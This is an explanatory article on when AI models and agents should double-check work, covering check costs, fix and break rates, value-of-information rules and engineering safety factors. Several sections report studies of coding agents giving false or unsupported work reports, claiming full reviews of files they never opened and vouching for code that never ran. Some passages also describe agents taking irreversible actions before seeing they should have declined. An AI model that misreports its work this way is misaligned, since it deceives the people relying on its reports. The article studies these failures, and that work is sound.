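# When an AI should double-check work that already looks correct

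## What it means for an AI to check its own work

A check is any step an AI model takes, after it has a result, to find out whether that result is wrong. Models re-add sums, reread instructions and run the programs they have just written. Most checks find nothing, and all of them take time and money, so developers have good reason to want fewer. But occasionally a check stops a parcel from going to the wrong house or a broken program from reaching customers, and nobody can tell in advance which check will do so.

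### Reasoning, agents and tokens

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. One token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* gives an example in which a model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147, divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21, then divides 147 by 21 and gets no remainder. The answer is 21, and the model then begins its reply. It might check the answer in one more line by confirming that 21 × 51 is 1071, 21 × 22 is 462, and 51 and 22 have no common factor.

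Users rarely see the trace. Anthropic, for example, returns a summary at most. Parts of a trace may also have little effect on the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the "thinking steps" of open models had minimal causal effect on their answers to maths questions. A line such as "let me double-check" is therefore weak evidence that a check took place.

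An agent is a model that acts through tools. It reads a request, calls a tool, reads the result, and continues until it has no more calls to make. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, runs the tools. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks a coding agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads the two relevant files, and edits one. It then checks its work by running the tests again, sees all three pass, and reports that it has fixed the bug.

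Companies charge by the token, including for a model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the model, one of the strongest on sale in late 2026, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a 500-token check costs two cents. The same check costs less than a tenth of a cent on GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model that OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed at $1.20 per million output tokens in September 2026. A full reasoning trace can take anywhere from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI. If a second model has to read 100,000 tokens of project files to check the work, the reading alone costs 80 cents at Fable's rate. At two cents a check, a service that gives a million answers a day would spend $20,000 a day on checking, and every user would wait a little longer.

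### Kinds of check

Five invented cases cover most of what models do when they check.

- Recomputing a sum. A model adds three invoice items, $18.40, $7.95 and $23.60, and gets $49.95. It adds them again from the bottom up and gets $49.95 again.
- Substituting an answer back into the equation. A model solves 4x − 5 = 19 and writes x = 7. Putting 7 back gives 23, so it solves the equation again and finds 6.
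- Running a test. A model writes a function that gives the number of days in a month. A test asks for February 2028, a leap year, and the function returns 28. The model repairs it.
- Re-reading the request. A model has written a good 90-word summary of a contract, in English. The request asked for French, and the model translates it.
- Looking up a stored address before shipping. A customer wants an order sent to "my usual address", and an agent has filled one in from an old email. Before it books the courier it opens the customer database, and finds the same address there.

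In a self-check, the model that produced the work reviews it without new information, for example by re-adding an invoice, substituting a solution back into an equation or rereading the request. An external check draws on something outside the model's own reasoning, such as a test run, a database lookup, or a review by another model or a person.

Checks also differ in their results. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rechecks in maths traces into confirmatory ones, which leave the result as it was, and corrective ones, which find an error and lead to a change. Most of these rechecks were confirmatory. In the examples above, the checks on the invoice and the address were confirmatory, while those on the equation, the function and the summary were corrective.

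A check can be confirmatory even when the result is wrong, because it failed to find the error. This is called a miss. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of real sessions between developers and coding agents, includes an example. A developer asked an agent to re-verify every item of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported a full review, including "executable verification", with 10 of 10 items in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and immediately got an error, because the database had no column for it.

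The address lookup is another kind of check, a protective one. Protective checks rarely find a problem, but they are worth doing because of the harm they prevent when they do. They matter most just before an irreversible action, meaning one that nobody can reasonably undo, such as making a payment, deleting data or sending a message.

### How training rewards or discourages checks

How much a model checks its work depends a good deal on its training. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. An outcome reward gives one point if the grader judges the final result right and none otherwise, regardless of how the model reached it. A check that turns a wrong answer into a right one raises that score, and Long and colleagues observe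 that training on task-level rewards makes models reflect on their work much more often. A length penalty discourages checking by subtracting from the reward for each token or step. If the penalty is 0.0001 per token, a right answer in 1,000 tokens scores 0.9, while the same answer with a 500-token confirmatory check scores 0.85, even though the check might have caught an error.

### Judging a check before it is made

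A model has to decide whether to check work that already looks correct before it knows what the check will find, so the decision should be judged by what the model knew at the time. A check that only confirms the answer uses tokens without changing the result, but it isn't necessarily a waste, just as buying fire insurance isn't necessarily a mistake if there is never a fire.

The value of a check depends on the whole run of similar cases, including the rare one where it catches an error. In the shipping agent example, with invented numbers, one address in 500 is wrong, a lookup costs one cent and always catches the error, and a lost parcel costs the shop $60. Over 500 orders, the shop spends $5 on lookups and saves $60. But 499 of those lookups change nothing, and anyone who reviewed one of them by itself would call it pointless.

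Hindsight can also make a check seem worthwhile when it wasn't. If a model spends $10 of tokens verifying the word count of an internal memo and finds it off by three, the check was corrective, but the error was too minor to justify the cost.

### Two opposite mistakes

An AI can go wrong by rechecking what is already settled. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* describes an example from ByteDance researchers in which a model reached the right answer after 500 tokens, then wrote another 452 cross-checking and rephrasing it. On MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, the right solution appeared well before the end of the trace in more than half of the problems the models got right.

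*Thinking Past the Answer* found that further reasoning can destabilise a solution that was already correct. The study cut reasoning traces short at successive points and forced the model to answer from each partial trace, which shows when a right answer first becomes available and whether the model then keeps it.

The other mistake is to hand over work that only looks right. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer whose program gave errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before anything used them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reexamined its routine only when challenged, and found that it discarded every database command because each chunk of commands began with a comment. The agent had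 made the edit, but its claim that the edit solved the problem was false, and running the program once would have shown this.

Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. A report can misdescribe sound work, so this figure doesn't measure how many programs were broken. But people often use these untrustworthy reports to decide whether to look further. Some reports describe checks that never took place. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, found six final reports on newly built agents that the records contradicted. In four of them, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

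In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents overstate how thoroughly they reviewed a set of files. They gave twelve models sets of files small enough to read in full, with planted errors that a careful reader would find. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files in its final response. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted errors at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

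Training on outcome rewards can make this worse if the grader is easy to satisfy. Yang and colleagues point out that an evaluator that accepts a claim of success without examining the records rewards the claim rather than the work.

A model can make both mistakes in the same piece of work, and one doesn't make up for the other. It can re-add the same column four times and never run the program that uses the total. Telling it to check everything more, or everything less, would not help much.

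### Why the author is a poor judge

In all these cases the work presumably looked correct to the model that made it. That is weak evidence, because a judgement of "correct" is informative only to the extent that the model would have judged wrong work differently. Suppose 10 of 100 results are wrong. If a self-check passes all 90 right ones and 8 of the 10 wrong ones, then 8 of the 98 that pass are wrong, so the risk of error has fallen only from 10% to about 8%. An external test that passes all the right ones and only 1 of the wrong ones lowers the risk to about 1%.

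A self-check can easily be weak, because whatever caused the error is often still there when the model looks again. A model that has taken "net sales" to mean gross sales will get the same wrong figure each time it correctly adds up the gross column. *SVSR* (2026), a paper on training models to verify their own reasoning, found that models had a pronounced bias towards confirming an answer when they checked it by solving the problem again, and attributed this to the influence of the earlier steps. When models looked for a contradiction instead, their verdicts were more balanced but less accurate overall.

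There is also evidence that models are less likely to correct an error when it appears as their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when the user had written it, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own answer. On average, 14 open models without reasoning training reached the right final answer 64.5% less often when the error appeared as their own. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, took wrong claims such as 5 × 16 = 96 from the model's reasoning and presented them, unchanged, as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The share of claims that models openly rejected rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, with a significant rise in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

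These results have limitations. Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections, but models often silently worked out the right answer without correcting the wrong claim. Both experiments also relied mainly on errors that the researchers had planted. When Tsui presented models' real errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and they may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The effect may also be weaker in current reasoning models. One small reasoning model in the study by Chen and colleagues, gpt-oss-20B, already rejected 76.7% of the wrong claims in its own reasoning. Even so, developers act on the general point. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends a second agent for code review, on the grounds that a reviewer with fresh context is less biased. Its sample checklist requires the agent to open a changed web page and click the button before calling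 the change complete, even if the edit went through.

### The order of the decisions

Anyone who runs or trains such a model has several decisions to make, and the later ones depend on the earlier.

1. Is a check worth its cost at all, and how large a margin should it have when the numbers are guesses?
2. How likely is the work to be wrong, and how often would a second look repair it or spoil it?
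3. Which check is least likely to repeat the original mistake?
4. Where in a long task should the check go, and when should checking stop?
5. Does training for brevity and speed remove the checks that pass these tests, and what kind of training would keep them?
6. Do the checks that remain still catch errors when someone plants them?

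## Working out whether a check is worth its cost

In the shipping example, the lookup caught every wrong address and never made a correct one wrong. Few checks are that reliable. A model that rereads its own contract summary may miss an error, fix it incorrectly, or change a sentence that was fine. A rule for when to check has to account for all three possibilities.

### The rule

The rule uses five quantities:

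- p is the chance that the work is wrong, given everything known before the check.
- f, the fix rate, is the share of wrong results that the check turns into right ones.
- b, the break rate, is the share of right results that the check turns into wrong ones.
- L is the loss if someone uses wrong work.
- k is the cost of the check in money, time or tokens.

Suppose an agent writes 10,000 price quotes, and 2% of them are wrong. Checking costs $0.50 per quote, fixes 60% of the wrong quotes and breaks 0.1% of the right ones. It therefore fixes 120 of the 200 wrong quotes and breaks about 10 of the 9,800 right ones. The company pays $5,000 for about 110 more right quotes, or about $45 for each one. Checking is worth the cost if a wrong quote costs the company more than that.

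The same sum works for a single quote. The chance that the check rescues it is p·f, and the chance that the check spoils it is (1 − p)·b. The difference, multiplied by the loss, is what the check saves on average, so the agent should check when

**(p·f − (1 − p)·b)·L > k**

Here the bracketed term is 0.02 × 0.6 − 0.98 × 0.001, or 0.01102, so the $0.50 check is worth running only if a wrong quote would cost more than $0.50 / 0.01102, or $45.37. If a wrong quote would cost $10, the check saves 11 cents on average and the agent should skip it. If a wrong quote would cost $3,000, the check saves $33 on average.

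### Checks that break good work

Suppose the same check breaks 2% of correct quotes instead of 0.1%. It still fixes 120 quotes, but it now spoils 196. The bracket is 0.012 − 0.0196, which is negative, so the check wouldn't be worth running even if it were free. The average damage per check grows with the stakes, from $7.60 when a wrong quote costs $1,000 to $7,600 when it costs $1 million.

Someone choosing a check for high-stakes work should consider how often it damages good work (its break rate) before considering its price. If a wrong quote costs $10,000, each extra tenth of a percentage point on the break rate costs $9.80 per check on average, almost twenty times the price of the check itself.

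*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) works out the same balance for any extra model call in an AI system, leaving out the call's cost. A check does more good than harm if its fix rate is greater than its break rate multiplied by (1 − p)/p. That multiplier is 3 when 75% of the work is already right and 19 when 95% is. In the quotes example it is 49, so a check that breaks 2% of the right quotes would have to fix more than 98% of the wrong ones. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) explains that strong reasoning models face this problem most because they have few errors left to fix.

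Reitich also tested whether rates measured on old tasks can guide decisions on new ones. In one experiment, a small model solved arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solution. Rates from two sets of problems correctly predicted that this step would do harm at every level of difficulty in a third set, where always using it cut accuracy from 84.9% to 64.9%. This was a fairly easy test, because the step was so harmful that the right decision was never to use it. On school maths problems, where the step was choosing between two candidate answers, the predicted gains and losses were only a few percentage points. The evidence there is weaker because Reitich grouped the problems after looking at the data.

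### Confirming an alarm before acting on it

A check with a high break rate may still be worth keeping if the agent tests its alarms before acting on them. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits each rate into two stages. A check fixes an error only if it raises an alarm and the repair then works. It breaks a right result only if it raises a false alarm and the resulting change makes the result wrong. A second test between the alarm and the change can prevent most of this damage.

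Suppose the check flags 75% of the wrong quotes and the repair works 80% of the time, which gives the fix rate of 60%. The check also flags 4% of the correct quotes, and half of the resulting changes do damage, which gives the break rate of 2%. Because correct quotes are so much more common, 72% of the quotes it flags are correct.

The agent now looks up the price list whenever the check raises an alarm, and changes the quote only if the list confirms the error. Suppose this lookup costs $2, confirms 90% of true alarms and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. It lowers the fix rate to 54% and the break rate to 0.1%. About one quote in 18 triggers the lookup, so the average cost per quote rises from $0.50 to about $0.61. The check was never worth its cost without the lookup, but with it the check is worthwhile if a wrong quote costs more than about $62.

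*When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system along these lines for answering questions about company accounts. The system first examines a draft answer without being allowed to edit it. It repairs the draft only if it predicts that enough of it is wrong, and then it may make only a narrow change. Across three sets of questions and three open models, the system recovered 14.6% of the facts that the drafts had missed or got wrong and damaged 2.1% of those they had right. A single general instruction to check and revise recovered 8.1% and damaged 6.7%. The system used 56% more tokens than the single instruction. Tests that removed parts of the system showed that most of the gain came from pointing the model to the relevant evidence and limiting the edit. So it helps to restrict what a repair may change, as well as to check that one is needed.

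### What information is worth

Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* gave decision analysis a general way to calculate how much a check is worth. The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the decision-maker sees the information first. If every possible result would lead to the same decision, the information is worth nothing, even if it removes a lot of doubt.

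Suppose a shop has a customer's address on file, with a 10% chance that it is out of date. The shop's agent can check it against a database that is right 90% of the time, whether the address is current or outdated. Over 100 such orders, 90 addresses are current and 10 are outdated. The database confirms 81 of the current addresses and 1 of the outdated ones, and flags the other 9 current and 9 outdated ones as wrong. A confirmed address now has only a 1.2% chance of being wrong, and a flagged one has a 50% chance. But if the agent ships every parcel to the address on file, whatever the result, ten still go to the wrong place and the shop has paid for 100 queries.

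Doctors use the same reasoning. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* compares two patients who may have tuberculosis. The test is useful for the first because the doctor would withhold treatment if the result were negative. The second is so likely to have the disease that the doctor would treat even after a negative result, so there is no need to test.

Language models often buy tests whose results they cannot use. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 simulated collaborations with unreliable partners, in which the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. The models bought 108 tests when the best choice was to skip testing, and 61 of those tests could not have lowered later costs. Six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 but reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. Some models also skipped worthwhile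 tests, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of 42 cases. Current models can judge this well, though. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at every stage in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

### One stored fact, three right decisions

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the value of information to agents that keep facts between sessions. In its main example, an agent has a shipping address that the user provided sixty days ago. Nothing has contradicted the address since, and the agent's recorded confidence in it is 0.72. The agent should use the address as it is for routine printed documents, but before shipping something valuable it should confirm the address, and decline to ship if it can't. The stored fact is identical in both cases, so the agent can't decide what to do from a score based only on the fact's age, source or confidence.

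They prove that, as the possible loss grows, the best decision can move from proceeding to verifying first, and then to declining without verifying at all. The address database above shows how. Suppose a query costs $1, and declining an order costs the shop $10 in lost profit and goodwill. The agent has three options:

- It can ship without checking. One address in ten is wrong, so the average cost is 10% of the loss.
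- It can check, and ship only if the database confirms the address. The query costs $1. The database disputes 18 orders in 100, and declining those costs an average of $1.80 per order. One order in 100 goes to a wrong address that the database confirmed, which adds 1% of the loss.
- It can decline straight away, for $10.

| Loss if the address is wrong | Ship without checking | Check, ship only if confirmed | Decline |
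|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $10.00 |
| $200 | $20.00 | $4.80 | $10.00 |
| $1,000 | $100.00 | $12.80 | $10.00 |

Shipping without checking is cheapest when the loss is below about $31. Checking is cheapest when the loss is between about $31 and $720. Above $720, the agent should decline.

When the loss from a mistake is large enough, the agent should decline without checking, because an imperfect check leaves too much risk. One in 82 of the addresses the database confirms is wrong, so at a loss of $1,000, shipping to a confirmed address costs $12.20 on average. Declining costs $10, so the agent would decline whatever the database returned, and the $1 query would be wasted.

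A more accurate check raises the limit. If the database were right 99% of the time, checking would be worthwhile up to a loss of about $7,900. If it were always right, there would be no upper limit as long as the query cost less than $9, because a perfect check would save the $10 cost of declining on the 90% of orders with good addresses.

### Declining or asking instead

The rule for price quotes had no upper limit because it compared only using the quote as it is with checking it first. Declining or asking someone is a third option. With the original break rate of 0.1%, about 0.9% of quotes are still wrong after the check. Suppose the agent can ask a sales manager, which takes $20 worth of the manager's time and always produces the right price. Once a wrong quote would cost more than about $2,170, going straight to the manager is cheaper than checking the quote and sending it.

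Some weak checks are also useful when the agent has a third option, which is to withhold the answer or ask an expert. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* points out that detecting an error doesn't help a model correct it if the model never learned the right answer. A check that finds such errors has a fix rate close to zero, so it isn't worth running under the rule, but the agent can still use it to decide when to take the third option.

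Asking also takes up someone's time, and people get annoyed by an assistant that asks about everything. *Value of Information* (2026) uses Howard's idea to decide when an agent should ask its user a question, weighing how much the answer would improve the final choice. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on a similar skill. Only a human operator knows some of the facts they need, and a good agent finds the few that would change its plan.

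Agents can't yet reliably tell when to decline or ask for clarification. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models did so in fewer than half. These models predate the current generation, but their ability to decline was largely unrelated to their general skill at tasks, so more capable models won't necessarily be better at this.

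Some of the agents recognised the problem only after taking an irreversible action, when declining could no longer protect the user. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one might cancel the flight, find that no window seat is available, and report that it couldn't rebook, leaving the user with no flight.

### Testing the idea in a simulation

Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, a gate that runs after an agent decides to act and before it acts. The gate lists the facts the action depends on and estimates the chance that each is wrong. It then calculates the value of each available check and runs the most valuable one. After each result, it updates its estimates and decides again whether to check further, proceed or decline. If a check shows that a fact has changed, the gate sends the agent back to make a new plan.

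The researchers tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents do things like send messages and change phone settings. In each test, an agent first built up a memory of true facts. The researchers then either secretly changed the simulated world or left it alone, and the agent worked from memory until it proposed an action. Only some of the changes affected facts that mattered for the action, and some checks were unreliable or unavailable. The researchers froze each proposed action so that every policy faced the same ones, and ran 640 test cases three times. The main results are below, with checking cost in arbitrary units (most checks cost one unit).

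| Policy | Cases where a harmful proposed action went ahead | Average checking cost | Cases where any action went ahead | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Always verify | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

The gate prevented more harm than always verifying did, and spent 38% less on checks. It also allowed actions in far fewer cases. Any policy can avoid harm by refusing to do anything, so it matters which actions the gate stopped. In this test, it let through every safe action that the agents first proposed. Two thirds of the proposed actions were harmful, so a good gate had to stop most proposals. In 31.8% of cases, the agent learned that something had changed and finished without taking an approved action. In 24%, the gate declined.

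Most of the safety improvement probably came from the gate's ability to decline actions. The always-verify policy usually went ahead after its checks, without accounting for the remaining risk. A simpler version of the gate accounted for that risk but didn't revise its choice of checks as results came in, and it also let no harmful actions through. Compared with that version, choosing each check according to its value reduced the resources used for checking by a third.

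The zero in the table covers only harm that the gate could have prevented by checking the facts behind the first action proposed. When the researchers counted everything that went wrong, including bad plans and misunderstood requests, 7% of cases with the gate ended in harm. The gate also performed less well in AppWorld, a second simulated environment, where Wang and colleagues used a simpler version of it. Harmful actions went ahead in 7.9% of cases, compared with 18.9% when the agent always proceeded. But the gate let through only 70.5% of the safe actions, and the agents completed 28% of their tasks instead of 35.5%. Agents that always verified completed only 11%. The AppWorld test used only 100 tasks, so its figures are rough.

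### What the calculation assumes

All of these calculations assume a known chance of error. In practice, a model often has only its own confidence to go on, and that can be badly wrong. When Wang and colleagues gave their gate the agent's raw confidence, it ran no checks and let harmful actions through in 65.8% of cases, almost as often as if the agent had always proceeded. When they corrected the confidence using past cases where they knew the truth, the rate of harmful actions fell to zero.

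A simple correction can bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked a model how confident it was in its answers to factual questions. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. An adjustment based on earlier answers reduced the gap to about 3 points. Even after adjustment, p is an estimate, so the decision needs some margin for error.

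Models can still make bad decisions when they have accurate probabilities. When Chu and Huang gave models the exact probabilities in 24 of their scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. It may be safer to have the harness do the arithmetic and leave the model to supply the facts.

The rule also assumes that missing an error and breaking good work cause the same loss, but the two losses can be very different. Suppose a bank's model approves payments, 2% of which are fraudulent. A check catches 60% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly blocks 2% of the good ones. These same rates made checking the quotes a bad idea, but if a fraudulent payment costs the bank $5,000 and a wrongly blocked one costs $30, the check saves about $59 per payment. When the losses differ, each needs its own term in the rule: p·f times the loss from a missed error, minus (1 −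 p)·b times the loss from a broken result.

Using an average loss can also waste money. Suppose 99 of 100 quotes would cost $10 if wrong and the last would cost $5,000. The average is about $60, so under the original rule it pays to check every quote, for a net gain of $16. Checking only the large one gains almost $55. Wang and colleagues' gate made this kind of distinction in simulations that changed only the size of the loss and kept the action and stored facts the same. It ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. In the high-loss cases it let no harmful actions through, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let them through 64.2% of the time. In the medium cases, however, both versions let harmful actions through 64.2% of the time. The protection therefore depends heavily on an accurate loss estimate, and the simulations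 left out harms such as reputational damage.

Finally, the rule assumes that the same person bears the loss L and the cost of the check k, which is often untrue. For example, a wrong quote might cost the customer $200 but the company that runs the agent only $20, because the company refunds part of the price. The check then saves $2.20 on average if the customer's loss is counted, but only $0.22 if the company counts just its own. At $0.50 per check, the company would save money by skipping a check that is worth more than four times its cost. A customer who pays nothing for checks has the opposite incentive and might want a $5 review of a $10 order. Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone who sets the losses by hand document them and have them audited, since those figures determine whose costs count.

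## Adding a margin when the numbers are uncertain

The break-even loss of $45.37 in the rule for price quotes may be less precise than it looks, because the company may be guessing how often its agent makes mistakes and what a wrong quote costs. Engineers face the same problem when they design a bridge without knowing the heaviest load it will carry, so they add strength that the bridge may never use.

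### The factor of safety

A structure's factor of safety is its strength divided by the load its designers expect. A beam that breaks at 150 tonnes and is expected to carry 100 has a factor of safety of 1.5. The extra 50 tonnes of strength usually go unused, but engineers include them because the load may be heavier than forecast, the steel may be weaker than average, and their model of the stresses may be slightly wrong.

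The factor alone doesn't tell anyone how safe the beam is, because that also depends on how much the strength and the load vary. The reliability index takes this into account:

**index = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)**

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically fall from their average. Suppose strength and load vary independently and both follow a bell curve. The strength averages 150 tonnes with a standard deviation of 15, and the load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The gap between them averages 50 tonnes, with a standard deviation of √(225 + 400), or 25. The index is therefore 50/25, or 2, and the chance that the load exceeds the strength is about 2.3%.

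Cutting the average strength by 13%, from 150 tonnes to 130, lowers the index to 30/25, or 1.2, and makes failure five times as likely, raising its chance to about 12%. Someone looking for savings might miss this and call those 20 tonnes unused, because the load is usually far below 150 tonnes.

Greater uncertainty can raise the chance of failure just as much. If the strength stays at 150 but the load's standard deviation is 40 instead of 20, the chance of failure is again about 12%. To bring the index back to 2, the engineers would need an average strength of about 185 tonnes, a factor of 1.85 instead of 1.5.

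### Buildings, aircraft and lifts

US building codes split the safety factor into parts. Larsen and Raju describe the method for steel in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*. Designers multiply the building's own weight by 1.2 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.6, then count only 90% of a beam's nominal strength. A beam that supports 20 tonnes of building and 20 tonnes of people and furniture therefore needs a nominal strength of about 62 tonnes, or 1.56 times the expected load. The factor for people and furniture is larger because their weight is harder to predict.

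For large passenger aircraft, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the factor of safety at 1.5. This number came from experience rather than a formula. According to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, the US Army Air Corps gathered flight data in the 1930s and saw that aircraft with a factor of about 1.5 were flying safely. Weight is a strong reason to keep the factor low, and Zipay and colleagues estimate that a factor of 1.25 would cut an aircraft's structural weight by 10.5%. Schmid's review of US Air Force practice gives 1.4 for crewed space vehicles and 1.25 for missiles.

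A small safety factor is enough for aircraft partly because designers apply it to the greatest load they expect on any aircraft in the fleet, and because manufacturers test materials and parts extensively. Inspections also help, and US federal regulations (eCFR) for smaller aeroplanes require inspections or other procedures to prevent failures from foreseeable loss of strength.

Lifts have much larger safety factors. For special access lifts, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Factor of Safety Suspension Means* requires at least 7, and 8 for some drive chains. Lifts can carry the extra rope because it weighs little compared with the building, and they need it because ropes wear as they bend over pulleys. The calculation also leaves out some of the real forces. Shen, Shen and colleagues point out in *On the Safety Factor of Suspension Ropes* that the European standard calculates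 the factor for a car standing at the lowest landing, although some designs put more force on the rope when the car is elsewhere. So a factor of 7 doesn't make a lift almost five times as safe as an aeroplane.

The aircraft rules in the eCFR also require extra margin, called a special factor, for any part that has an uncertain critical design value, is likely to deteriorate before its normal replacement, or varies in quality because of how people make or inspect it.

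### A margin for checks

Uncertainty calls for a margin in checking too. Suppose the company guesses that a wrong quote costs $30. The $0.50 check then saves only 33 cents in losses on average, so the agent should skip it. But if the guess is rough and the true figure is equally likely to be $3, $30 or $300, the average is $111. The check then saves $1.22 in losses on average, so it is worth running.

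The average is higher than the guess because an overestimate would be off by $27, while an underestimate would be off by $270. The table shows how the margin grows with the uncertainty. In each row, the true loss is equally likely to be the guess, the guess multiplied by the number shown, or the guess divided by it.

| How far off the guess may be | Average loss per $1 guessed | Check if the calculated saving is above | Check if the guessed loss is above |
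|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $1.00 | $0.50 | $45 |
| 2 times | $1.17 | $0.43 | $39 |
| 5 times | $2.07 | $0.24 | $22 |
| 10 times | $3.70 | $0.14 | $12 |

The same applies to the chance of error, p. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely, the best guess may be 1%, but the average is 3.7%. The margin corrects for using a typical value where the rule needs an average, so a company that knows the average from good records should use it without a margin. One exception is a loss that the company couldn't survive, which should get more weight than its average alone would give it.

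Adding a margin to L doesn't make a check worthwhile if it breaks more good work than it repairs. If the break rate is the uncertain number, the agent should be more reluctant to change work based on the check, and should first confirm that any error it flags is real.

Adding a margin can also mean the agent shouldn't proceed at all. With the address database, checking was the cheapest choice for losses between about $31 and $720. If the shop guesses a loss of $400 but $40 and $4,000 are just as likely, the average is $1,480, which is above that range, so the agent should decline the order.

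### What margins cost

A margin wastes money when the numbers are reliable. Suppose the company knows from its records that a wrong quote costs $15 on average but still applies the tenfold margin in the table. It would then spend $5,000 checking 10,000 quotes to prevent about $1,650 of losses.

People can also use a margin as a substitute for understanding. Zipay and colleagues explain that the aircraft factor covers loads above the design limit, the bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed. It isn't meant to make up for a wrong analysis, a poor design or a missing fastener. They also report that, early in the Space Shuttle programme, engineers agreed to use calculation, with a factor of 2.0, to certify modifications to some Air Force payloads that had already passed strength tests. Use of that factor then spread through the Shuttle and space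 station programmes until people used it to justify not testing structures at all. Similarly, a company that tells its agent to check everything twice might feel excused from finding out whether the checks catch anything.

Margins also multiply when several people add them. Larsen and Raju write that spacecraft designers generally multiply early load estimates by at least 1.5 to allow for immature models. With the usual factor of 1.4 on top, the structure has to withstand at least 2.1 times the predicted load. They call the first factor arbitrary and say it adds weight that engineers may never be able to remove. Removing weight later is also expensive. Zipay and colleagues put the budget for it at $10,000 a pound on Apollo and $50,000 a pound on the Shuttle. Margins could multiply in the same way for an AI agent. If a developer doubles p to be safe, a manager doubles L and an operator halves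 the threshold for checking, the total margin is eightfold, and possibly none of them knows it. It is better to collect unpadded estimates and add one margin at the end.

Modern building codes deal with these problems by calibrating their factors. As Larsen and Raju explain, code writers choose a class of structures and a target reliability, then look for the simplest set of factors that brings designs close enough to the target. US steel codes aim for a reliability index of 3.0 for beams and other members and 4.5 for the connectors between them, using a version of the index based on the ratio of strength to load. Targets also depend on the consequences of failure, with the acceptable chance ranging from about 1 in 8,000 a year for structures that pose little risk to life and don't fail suddenly to 1 in 10 million a year for essential facilities.

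Calibration can show where a margin is too large. When NASA designed a lighter external tank for the Shuttle, engineers applied a safety factor of 1.25 to steady, highly predictable loads and kept 1.4 for the rest. This helped them remove 6,000 pounds. But calibration is slow, and for steel buildings it took seven years of research.

A company could calibrate its checks similarly by choosing an acceptable rate of harmful errors, testing different margins on past cases with known outcomes, and keeping the smallest margin that meets the target. It could then reduce the margin as its estimates improved, just as spacecraft engineers reduce their early load factor once they have built the structure and verified their model.

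### Why margins wear away

People often reduce a margin because nothing has gone wrong. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) gave a general account of how this happens, picturing work as taking place inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, the staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers move away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and workers move away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the work towards the third. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and over time they keep the cheaper and easier ones.

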